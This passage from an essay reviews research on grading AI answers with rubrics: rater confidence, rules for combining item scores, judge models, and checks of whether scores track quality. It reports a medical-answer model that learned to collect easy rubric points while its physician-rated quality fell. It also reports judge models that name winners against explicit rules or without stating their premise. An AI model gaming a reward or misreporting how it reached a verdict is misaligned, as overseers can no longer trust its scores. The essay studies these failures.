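The 5.2% figure probably also rests on very few corrections per pair. Sinha and Pandey put overall survival at 98.4%, which would leave about 2,500 overturned corrections out of roughly 157,000. Even if all of those came from the 577 pairs, each pair would have fewer than five on average. Both researchers work for Docyt, which sells the system, and they studied only that product. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that raters are right because they work steadily and rarely change their minds.

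The same study had more success predicting which of the AI's choices the bookkeepers would correct. A separate model combined the AI's own confidence with other information, such as how often reviewers had confirmed its choices for the same vendor or client. It gave a confirmed choice a higher score than a corrected one 84.5% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the AI's confidence alone. Of the 20% of transactions with the lowest scores, bookkeepers had corrected 92.5%. Reviewing only those transactions would have missed 29.1% of all corrections.

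Sinha and Pandey call this score the model's self-knowledge, which is an overstatement because much of the added information comes from a track record that someone else keeps. A rubric auditor could use past error rates on each criterion in the same way, without any confidence reports.

### When people see the AI's answer first

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to state their confidence as a probability before and after they saw an AI's answer. Each question had two possible answers, and the questions covered law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Few participants were likely to know the answers already.

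In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, asked GPT-3.5 about them, and then answered again. GPT-3.5's answer was right on three of each person's four questions. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting GPT-3.5's answer. The probability they gave to that answer rose from about 53% to 81%. It rose less when GPT-3.5 was wrong, so people had some ability to spot its mistakes.

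Half of the participants first read arguments the AI had written for both possible answers. Reading them didn't clearly improve accuracy overall. It did improve accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

In the second experiment, people had much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The same thing happened in a second wave of participants, who received $15 for each correct answer. Final accuracy was 74%, or 73% for those who also received the AI's suggestions about what to research.

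Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. That is plausible, but a wrong answer that fools GPT-4 may also look right to someone who searches the web with an open mind. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare these participants with people who did the same research without seeing the AI's answer. The study had only ten such people, recruited separately. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 participants in the main experiment, but two of them scored higher than all 106.

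A rater's confidence after seeing another verdict doesn't reliably show what the rater could have worked out alone. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found a related problem in a memory test that asked people whether ideas were their own or an AI's, and how confident they were. Their confidence separated right from wrong answers well for ideas they had produced without AI, but hardly at all when they had used AI for only part of the work.

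### Language models' confidence in their own verdicts

The evidence on models is more detailed, since researchers can easily collect thousands of verdicts. Servajean and Servajean asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 to judge whether a phrase was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from a sentence. The models also rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 phrases, and 10,000 sentences for each of the other two tasks.

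| Task | Model | d' | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

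All nine M-ratios are below 1, so each model's confidence was less informative than its skill at the task would allow. GPT-5's ratio barely changed from task to task, but Mistral's fell from 0.90 to 0.69. A good result on one kind of item may therefore not carry over to another.

The task of spotting a missing "the" is the most like a rubric item, and there Mistral's M-ratio of 0.69 makes its confidence look more useful than it is. Its AUROC2 was only 0.55, so its confidence would hardly help anyone find its mistakes. This is partly due to low skill at the task, and partly because the models used less of the confidence scale than on the positive-or-negative task, which left many verdicts with the same confidence rating.

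In separate runs, the prompt warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 then became less likely to give that answer in all three tasks, and the other models usually shifted the same way, but less. A judge model's leniency can evidently depend on how its instructions describe the stakes, so an audit should use the same instructions as the real grading.

M-ratio needs a two-choice verdict, which an open question such as "Who wrote this novel?" doesn't provide. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, instead used a measure from information theory:

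$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct before the confidence is known. This uncertainty is greatest when half of the answers are correct. The numerator is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty on average. The measure is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it fully separates correct from wrong answers.

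Take the rater who was right on 300 of 400 items and had an AUROC2 of 0.60. The uncertainty about its verdicts is 0.811 bits at first and 0.789 bits, on average, once its confidence is known. This gives

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{0.811 - 0.789}{0.811} \approx 0.03$$

so its confidence removes only about 3% of the uncertainty.

Cacioli tested four small open models on 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 224,000 trials in all. Confidence again came from the probabilities of the words in each answer. The table gives the results at a temperature of 1.0 on TriviaQA, the larger of the two question sets.

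| Model | Accuracy | meta-$I_{2r}$ | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.76 |

Filtering answers by confidence helped more when the confidence was more informative. When Cacioli kept only the half of the answers with the highest confidence, accuracy rose by 26 points for Llama-3-8B-Base but by only 17 for Gemma. Gemma was still more accurate on the answers kept, at 80.1% against 74.0%, because it had been much more accurate before the filtering. For all four models, confidence was less informative about science and technology than about any other subject.

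An earlier version of the paper reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. This was largely because the automated marker often rejected correct answers that were part of a longer sentence, which penalised wordy models. Correcting this raised Mistral's accuracy from 42.7% to 56.0% and moved its confidence from the most informative of the four models to the third. On the second set of questions, the corrected results show no relation between accuracy and informativeness. In a sample of answers that the new marker rejected, people still judged 18.4% to be correct.

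Liu and colleagues describe language models' metacognitive sensitivity, or how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as generally weak to moderate across the wider literature. On a few tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, some commercial models have shown higher sensitivity than people, but those experiments often had fewer than 50 examples. Long chains of reasoning can improve a model's answers while making it worse at assessing them. In one set of experiments, models, unlike people, also struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had done.

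### Judge models that grade rubrics

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that judge models usually give only a yes or no for each rubric item, so their published verdicts often include no confidence estimates to audit. The paper predicts that judges will be nearly certain about format and length but much less reliable on tone or helpfulness.

That seems right for many items, but an item can have a definite answer and still be hard to judge. Whether someone has removed a "the" is a recorded fact, yet DeepSeek and Mistral reached a d' of about 1.25, which corresponds to an accuracy of only about 73% for an unbiased rater. Some deletions leave a perfectly good sentence, so no rater could catch them all.

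According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), an auditor needs an answer key and separate false acceptance and false rejection rates for each checklist item to find out where a judge goes wrong. Some researchers instead report a reliability coefficient for a whole group of items, but this can rise when a judge's errors cluster. For the tenant's rubric, the auditor would measure how often the judge accepts a wrong deadline and how often it rejects a right one.

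## Combining item results into an overall verdict

A rater who judges every item correctly still needs a rule for combining the results into one verdict. Suppose there are two replies to the tenant. Reply A gives the right deadline and a draft letter, but it runs to 260 words and would annoy the landlord. Reply B is short and has a good tone, but it omits the deadline and the letter. Both propose a proportionate step. A therefore passes items 1, 3 and 4, and B passes items 2, 4 and 5. Assume that nobody disputes these results, even for the value items.

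The table applies some common combination rules to the two replies. Weights are in the order of the items.

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.6 | 0.6 | Tie |
| Weights 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | A |
| Weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | B |
| All must pass | Fail | Fail | Neither |
| Deadline as a veto item, then equal weights | 0.6 | 0 | A |
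| Word limit as a veto item, then equal weights | 0 | 0.6 | B |
| Dominance | Better on 1 and 3 | Better on 2 and 5 | Undecided |

The first set of weights suits a tenant who mainly wants the money back, and the second suits one who wants something short that avoids conflict. The item results don't show which tenant is asking.

### What each rule assumes

Many benchmarks weight every item equally. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, the base score is the share of items passed. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building the indices that rank countries, points out that equal weighting is still a form of weighting. How much each part of the task counts also depends on how the writer divided up the rubric. Suppose the writer splits the letter item into three: is there a letter, does it name the sum owed, and does it set a date for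 payment? If A's letter does all of this, A now passes five items out of seven and B passes three, so A wins what used to be a tie, although neither reply has changed.

Giving less weight to items that rise and fall together would partly correct this, but the OECD handbook warns against doing so automatically. In one index, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. That correlation can't show whether the two items are duplicates or separate aspects of going online that both deserve full weight.

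When experts set the weights, they choose openly how much each item counts. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) grades financial spreadsheets on 129 criteria, with weights from 0.08% for using the right file type to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation. A fixed formula produces the weights, but the researchers set its constants by judgment. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists methods that get weights from data instead, by learning them from people's preferences, deriving them from correlations among the criteria, or adjusting them during training. According to the handbook, weights are value judgments whichever method produces them. That seems right even for learned weights, since somebody has to decide whose preferences to learn from.

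In a weighted sum, weights also determine how much doing well on one item makes up for failing another, though people tend to think of them only as measures of importance. Under the first set of weights, missing the deadline lowers an answer's score by 0.3, but being short and polite makes up two thirds of that. Someone who said the deadline was three times as important as brevity may not have meant to allow this.

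Under an all-must-pass rule, strength on one item cannot make up for failure on another. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) uses this rule to grade answers to 70 professional requests about spreadsheets, with about 11 criteria per request. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion in 38.3% of attempts. *ShellBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday tasks, passes a task only if the work meets every correctness and safety criterion. The rule makes sense when a nearly complete answer is useless or dangerous, such as a list of expiring leases that leaves out three of them. But a minor failed item counts as much as a serious one, and a good answer fails if even one item is wrongly marked as failed.

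All-must-pass scores can also hide differences between models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 software tasks. Four of them earned full marks on only 1.0% to 3.8% of attempts, so a pass/fail score would have made those four look almost equally bad. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and one was clearly ahead of the other three.

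Veto items let a rubric enforce a few essential requirements without making every item essential. Vrdoljak and colleagues use two strengths of veto. A submission that fails a "blocker" can't score above a cap, for example 0.60. A submission that fails a "gate", such as a rule against changing the project's own tests, scores zero. The strength of the veto can decide the winner. Under the second set of weights, B leads by 0.8 to 0.4 but misses the deadline. If the deadline is a blocker with a cap of 0.60, B drops to 0.60 and still wins. If it is a gate, B drops to zero and loses.

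In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer gets no reward if it fails one essential item or only partly satisfies two. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) varies the rule by task. Instructions for a milling machine score zero if the tool would collide with something, while the score for recreating a game is a plain average of the answers to yes/no questions.

Dominance requires the fewest assumptions. One answer wins only if it is better on at least one item and worse on none. A reply that passed items 1, 3, 4 and 5 would dominate A, and it would beat A under any positive weights. But dominance often gives no winner. Each of five items can favour A, favour B or favour neither, so there are $3^5 = 243$ possible patterns. In 180 of them, at least one item favours each answer, so neither wins. Dominance also involves a value judgment, because it lets even the most trivial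 item block a winner. If B's only advantage were that it kept to the word limit, A still couldn't win.

### How the rule affects training

The choice of rule matters when a developer trains a model on the result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with a weighted sum of rubric items as the reward. The model's score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly stated an emergency referral, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for that case.

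The researchers attribute the loss to adding up points for individual items. Each item is worth a fixed number of points, however hard it is, so a reminder to drink water can earn as much as the right decision about whether the patient needs urgent care, and the model learned to collect the easy points. To test this explanation, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion and changed only the scoring rule, so that an answer earned points for a group of criteria only if it met all of them. The score on the physicians' criteria rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Changing the weights left the score at 25.3, and training the model to write answers 42% shorter left it at 27.1.

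This is good evidence that the rule matters, although a judge model applied the physicians' criteria, and the grouped version still did much worse than the untrained model. The sum did beat the researchers' own grouping method on a benchmark of research questions, where breadth was part of the goal.

In another variant, the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single score. That did about as well as the best grouping method, at 36.7. But the judge decides how to combine the items, so nobody can tell which trade-offs it made.

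*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that, with the items and their verdicts held fixed, neither a different weighting scheme nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved the results. It concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. New weights didn't help in the medical study either. This is to be expected if many pairs of answers are easy, because positive weights can't change the winner when one answer does at least as well on every item and better on at least one. Changing the weights can therefore flip the winner of a close pair while barely moving the average over a whole benchmark.

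### When a rubric settles the verdict

A rubric writer doesn't have to choose exact weights. It may be enough to say which weights are permitted and check whether they all agree. Let $x_k$ be 1 if only A passes item $k$, −1 if only B does, and 0 if the item doesn't separate them. A's lead over B is then

$$g(w) = \sum_k w_k x_k$$

which for the tenant's two replies is

$$g(w) = w_1 - w_2 + w_3 - w_5$$

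A's lead, $g(w)$, is 0.4 under the first set of weights and −0.4 under the second. The rubric supports a verdict for A only if $g(w)$ is positive for every permitted set of weights, and a verdict for B only if it is negative for every one. If the sign changes between permitted sets, the rubric doesn't determine a winner, and choosing one requires a judgment that the rubric doesn't contain.

The distinction between necessary and possible preferences comes from research on decision-making. In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) call a preference necessary if it holds under every scoring function compatible with a person's stated choices, and possible if it holds under at least one. If the person has stated no choices, the only necessary preferences are cases of dominance, where one option is at least as good as the other on every criterion. Each stated choice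 can rule out some scoring functions and so make more preferences necessary.

Vague statements about importance often settle less than they seem to. Suppose the tenant's rubric says only that the deadline matters most. The weights 0.3, 0.25, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.25 satisfy that, and B wins by 0.6 to 0.5. A firmer statement can settle it. Say that every item must carry at least 0.1 and the deadline at least 0.4. The worst case for A gives the deadline 0.4, the letter and the proportion item 0.1 each, and the remaining 0.4 to length and tone. A's lead is then

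$$0.4 + 0.1 - 0.4 = 0.1$$

so A wins under every permitted set of weights. If the minimum for the deadline were 0.3, the worst case would be −0.1 and the rubric would again leave the winner open.

### Judges that pick a winner anyway

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether judge models decline to pick a winner in such cases. They call it "silent value completion" when a verdict names a winner without stating the extra premise it needs. They use the term to describe the verdict, not what the model was thinking.

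Their test, TradeoffBench, uses simple tasks such as adding numbers or converting units, so that a program can check every item. Each answer passes or fails on five items: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In one example, two answers both say correctly that 66 is larger than 11, but only the first includes all the required facts and only the second keeps to the word limit. Of the benchmark's 4,200 pairs of answers, one answer dominates the other in 2,566, the two are equal on every item in 289, and the items conflict in 1,345.

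In the main experiment, the judges received the exact item results, so they didn't have to read the answers. They also received a complete rule: pick a winner if one answer dominates, report equality if all items are equal, and otherwise report that the result is undetermined. The instructions banned added weights, priorities and majority votes. The judges were six open models with any reasoning mode switched off. All six got every case of dominance and equality right, but they also picked winners when items conflicted, where the rule required them to report "undetermined".

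| Model | Picked a winner | Picked the same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |

The last column comes from a repeat in which the two answers swapped places. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed with the same answer after the swap. All 577 were for the answer that won more items, even though the instructions had banned deciding by majority. In conflicts where each answer won the same number of items, no model chose the same answer in both orders.

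Those 577 are only about a quarter of the 2,233 winners the models picked in the original order. GLM picked whichever answer came first in both orders on 766 pairs. So "value completion" is a generous description of most of the violations, since a judge that changes its choice when the answers swap places isn't applying consistent priorities.

Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. Pan and colleagues ran three models on all 243 possible patterns, presented in several formats and in both orders. With reasoning on, the models named a winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts and got every case of dominance and equality right. With reasoning off, the same models named a winner in 2,075 of 9,720. So models that reason can follow an explicit rule almost without error, at least when they receive the item results.

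Reasoning can't supply a rule for combining items when the rubric gives none. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger model with reasoning, read the answers themselves in 200 conflict pairs, each in both orders, for 400 judgments. Under the explicit rule, it never picked a winner. When the instructions asked for an overall assessment and left the trade-offs open, it picked a winner 176 times. It stated its premise in 52 of these cases, for example that one answer won more items, and gave no premise in 119, or 29.8% of the 400 judgments. The other 5 were ambiguous.

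It's debatable how serious this is. The model answered 220 times that the result was undetermined, and it mostly picked winners where many people would. It named a winner 95.8% of the time when one answer won four items and the other won one, but in only 2 of 24 judgments on splits like the tenant's, with two items each way. The instructions allowed an explanation without requiring one, and 52 of the 119 replies contained no prose beyond the item results and the verdict. Requiring the model to state the premise might fix much of this. Still, a developer who reads "A is better" can't tell that the judge counted items, and might assume that the verdict followed from the rubric.

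### The same rule with someone else's scores

A judge can follow the dominance rule perfectly and still reach a verdict that the person it stands in for would reject. Pan and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also give an overall preference. They applied the rule to each person's own item scores and checked the result against that person's overall preference. Then they applied the rule to the average of the other three people's scores instead.

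They compared the two versions on 2,707 judgments where both produced a winner. The rule contradicted the overall preference 16 times (0.6%) with the person's own scores and 780 times (28.8%) with the other people's scores. Scores from a single other person gave a similar result on a smaller set of judgments (29.9%, against 0.55% for the person's own), so averaging wasn't the cause.

The 0.6% may look better than it should because the same person gave the item scores and the overall preference, and someone who already prefers an answer may mark it higher on every item. The 28.8% also reflects how broad the items are, since people understand "helpful" in different ways. Substituting another person's verdicts should matter less when the items are checkable, but this experiment didn't include any checkable items.

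Judge models face the same difficulty. The researchers picked 23 conflict pairs on which all four people agreed on the direction of every item, then gave four reasoning models the explicit rule and the full text. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. Both models followed the rule, but they had scored the items differently from the people, and by their own scores one answer dominated.

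The same 23 pairs also provide the most direct evidence that item results don't determine the overall verdict. On seven of them, people who agreed about the direction of every item chose opposite winners, including four where their item scores were identical. This never happened on the 50 other pairs with the same level of agreement, where one answer dominated or the two were equal. Twenty-three pairs are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but one case is enough to show that people with the same item scores can reach different verdicts.

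### Fixing the weights in advance

Once someone has declared a rule for combining item results, a program can apply it, and the resulting verdict can serve as the answer key for the rater's overall verdict. The auditor can also check that the rule existed before grading began and that any judge who went beyond it said so. Pan and colleagues suggest using the program's verdict in place of the rater's, which guarantees that the verdict follows from the reported item scores. In their tests, this didn't clearly improve agreement with people.

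No answer key can establish that the deadline item deserves a weight of 0.3 rather than 0.1. The people affected can set the weights in advance, though, and this settles a good deal. Two raters with the same item results must then reach the same verdict, nobody can choose weights after seeing which reply they prefer, and anyone who objects knows which number to dispute. The OECD handbook similarly accepts that there is no objective way to set weights for country rankings and asks for a transparent process instead.

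Whose weights to use is still an open question. According to the handbook, asking experts, citizens and politicians for weights is feasible when a national policy has a well-defined basis, but international comparisons often have no such basis, or have contradictory ones. A company that advises thousands of tenants is closer to the international case, because its tenants have different priorities. One tenant has left the country and only wants the money, while another still rents a different flat from the same landlord.

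A group that can't agree on exact weights may be able to agree on limits. Pan and colleagues tried this on 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people judged AI systems on task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety, and also chose an overall winner. Dominance alone decided 78.0% of the comparisons. The researchers then required each criterion to carry between 0.2 and 0.4 of the total weight. If three criteria favour one system and the fourth, with weight $w$, favours the other, the first system's lead is

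$$(1 - w) - w = 1 - 2w$$

which is at least 0.2 when $w$ can't exceed 0.4. The limits therefore settle every three-to-one conflict, and they raised the share of decided comparisons to 80.5%. The new decisions contradicted people's overall choices more often than the old ones, at 3.9% against 0.9%, but 3.9% is still low.

A different group might set different limits on the weights. The researchers also tried a version in which trust and safety could have a weight of up to 0.55. A system that wins on the other three criteria but loses on safety can then trail by as much as 0.1, so the rule left 238 such cases undecided. Choosing between the two sets of limits means deciding how much better a system must be in other ways to make up for being less safe.

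People can reveal their limits on the weights through choices instead of stating them, as Greco and colleagues proposed. Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier choices from each of 80 people in MultiPref to narrow the permitted weights, then predicted each person's later preferences from that person's item scores. This settled 110 comparisons that dominance had left open. In the 106 where the person had a clear preference, the prediction was wrong 16 times, an error rate of 15.1%, compared with 0.7% for dominance. Using up to eight choices didn't help.

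For two of the 80 people, no permitted set of weights fitted even the earlier choices. They may have been careless or followed a rule that a weighted sum can't express. For example, a tenant might reasonably think a draft letter helps if the deadline is right but hurts if it is wrong, because the landlord would then receive a demand based on a mistake. No single weight for the letter item can capture that, so the rubric would need a separate rule for the combination, which somebody would also have to decide.

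## Testing whether item scores track overall quality

A rubric's items and weights produce a score, but the answer with the higher score isn't necessarily better. Suppose a developer ranks 50 answers to tenants' questions by rubric score. To check whether the better answers rank higher, the developer needs another measure of quality. Overall ratings are the obvious choice, but if they conflict with the rubric scores, either could be wrong.

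### Finding a standard of comparison

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe three indirect tests. The simplest is whether raters agree. If two people rank the same answers very differently, at least one of the rankings is a poor guide to quality. Close agreement proves less, because both may be responding to something irrelevant, such as length.

Researchers can also use an outside outcome, such as whether the landlord repaid the deposit. The outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the advice, but it does depend on the landlord and the strength of the tenant's case. Similarly, court results are a poor measure of legal writing because a well-written brief can lose when the facts favor the other side. Outside standards are more informative when little else varies, such as when doctors with different amounts of training all examine the same patient.

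The remaining option is to write answers that differ in quality. A researcher could take a good answer to the tenant, make it vaguer, and check that its score falls. A method that passes this test can detect the change, but the change may involve more than quality. If the vaguer answer is also shorter, a rater who just prefers long answers will pass too.

### Preferences against rubrics in JudgmentBench

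For JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers of different quality to 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favour. The tasks came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed it. The model's instructions listed six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, and set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate".

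The graders were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each of the three levels and either scored them all with the rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers alternated between the two methods and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

The researchers pooled the verdicts on each task into a ranking of the three levels, then compared it with the intended order. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which for three levels is

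$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{4}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a level's intended position and its actual one. A perfect ranking scores 1, a ranking that swaps two neighbouring levels scores 0.5, and a complete reversal scores −1. Averaged over the 30 tasks, preferences scored 0.908 and rubrics 0.150. Preferences were also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes per evaluation against 4.73.

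The figure of 0.908 makes individual lawyers look better than they were. A single preference favoured the higher-level answer only 66.9% of the time, but about 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each independently had a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority would be right with probability

$$\sum_{k=9}^{17} \binom{17}{k}\, 0.669^k \, 0.331^{17-k} \approx 0.93$$

The pooled preferences put 91% of the pairs in the intended order. Pooling improved the rubric results only slightly. The higher-level answer got the higher score 54.2% of the time in individual gradings (counting ties as half) and in 57% of pairs when scores were averaged. More graders won't help if a rubric doesn't reward the differences between the levels. The individual figures are probably the fairer comparison, and preferences still do better by 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to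 18.6).

### Length and the intended order

The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have picked the higher-level one almost every time. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones.

To test the effect of length, the researchers kept the excellent answers and had the model write new lower-level answers, each longer than the excellent answer by as much as the old one had been shorter. For example, a pair with 1,000 and 600 words would become one with 1,000 and 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these reversed pairs. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

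Yang and colleagues then split the original advantage into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that doesn't, assuming that the reversal changes only the sign of $L$:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so length accounts for about 66% of the advantage over chance. With answers of equal length, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent one about 57% of the time. That isn't much better than the rubrics' 54.2%, but nobody scored the reversed pairs with a rubric, and the data are compatible with any $Q$ from 0.007 to 0.132.

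The length effect makes the main result much weaker evidence for preferences than it first appears. The effect isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, and rewriting an answer to a target length may change its quality.

The intended order may also not be the true order of quality, since a model told to be "good" rather than "excellent" won't always write a worse answer. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the variation realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs. However, the seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher-level answer only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the three with the least experience. The senior lawyers may have been careless, or they may have seen little merit in the longer answers. The groups are too small to tell, but if the senior lawyers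 were right, a rubric's failure to recover the intended order partly reflects errors in that order.

The design also varied all six qualities together, whereas a real draft might be thorough but imprecise. When the researchers mixed the levels within an answer and used GPT-5.4 rather than lawyers as the judge, comparisons still beat rubrics, by 58% to 45%.

### Whether the supplied rubrics were to blame

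The rubrics seem to have been poor at separating these answers. When the researchers compared lawyers' scores on the same criterion for answers from different levels, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent answers got more points than good ones in 13.3% of these comparisons and fewer in 11.1%. Most items in a sample of five rubrics concerned completeness. On such an item, an answer that mentions a point may get the same mark as one that explains it well, just as the tenant's deadline item doesn't reward an explanation of how to count the days. Splitting the items that every answer meets, as Shen and colleagues did, might have produced a more discriminating rubric.

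Penalties caused a further problem when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. It awarded excellent answers more points on average than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4), but it also deducted more from them (3.0 against 1.9). Excellent answers therefore had a lower net score, 7.3 against 7.5. Without deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked the excellent answer above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

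The experiment also changed two things at once, because lawyers either compared whole answers or scored single answers item by item. Nobody gave single answers an overall score or compared pairs item by item. The advantage may therefore come from comparing answers, which people often find easier than scoring them in isolation, rather than from judging them whole. Comparison can evidently be combined with criteria. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites a study of US exams in which a judge model that compared answers using the rubric did as well as one that scored them separately.

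JudgmentBench gives good reason to distrust a rubric that nobody has tested on the kind of answers it will grade. It is weaker evidence against dividing a judgment into items, because writing better items or comparing answers on each item might have closed much of the gap.

### Itemised and whole-answer judge models

A cleaner test of itemising keeps the task and the judge the same. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked judge models whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported.

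In one design, the judge listed the answer's claims and checked each against the reference. In another, it considered correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without breaking the answer into claims. In a third, it listed the reference's claims and checked whether the answer covered them. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on 400 answers from each of three question sets.

| Question set | Lists the answer's claims | Whole-answer rubric | Lists the reference's claims |
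|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| ASQA | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| QAMPARI | 92.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The whole-answer rubric beat a list of the answer's claims on ASQA and QAMPARI for all four judge models tested. The incomplete answers in these sets contained only half of the expected content, and a list of an answer's claims can't show what the answer leaves out. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it listed the answer's claims, but 87% when it listed the reference's claims.

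On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers were common misconceptions, listing the answer's claims worked at least as well as the whole-answer rubric for every judge, and clearly better for two. Checking claims one by one may make a contradiction easier to notice.

Zhang made the incomplete answers mechanically, and listing the reference's claims almost repeats the operation that defined the correct label. When Zhang personally labelled 60 answers, he thought nine incomplete ones were good enough to count as supported. Under those labels, listing the answer's claims ranked first for every judge and listing the reference's claims ranked last. The methods differed by only a few answers, but the results show how the best way to itemise depends on whether quality means accuracy or full coverage. The tenant's rubric resembles the reference list, because its writer decided what a good answer needs before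 seeing any answers. An answer that omits the deadline therefore fails item 1, even if everything it says is true.

Judges may not need checklist items in every case. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) ran each judge model ten times without a checklist and added one only where its verdicts varied. It tested eight judges with six ways of generating checklists. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations when judges compared pairs of answers, but in none when they scored single answers.

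Some checklist items moved the judge's scores away from people's scores. Furuhashi and colleagues inspected a sample of these items and found more than 85% usable, and most of the usable ones matched criteria that people had written. The human scores were themselves unreliable, since three experts' ratings of single answers correlated at only 0.353 on the easier requests and 0.519 on the harder ones. A sound item may therefore fail to track an overall score because the score is unreliable.

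### Experts who used items and rankings

People sometimes agree with each other more when they use checklists than when they rank whole answers. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, collected 413 business problems from 47 European professionals and had two experts evaluate six models' answers to each. The experts completed a checklist written for the problem, scored five general qualities such as reasoning and communication from 1 to 5, and ranked the answers by preference.

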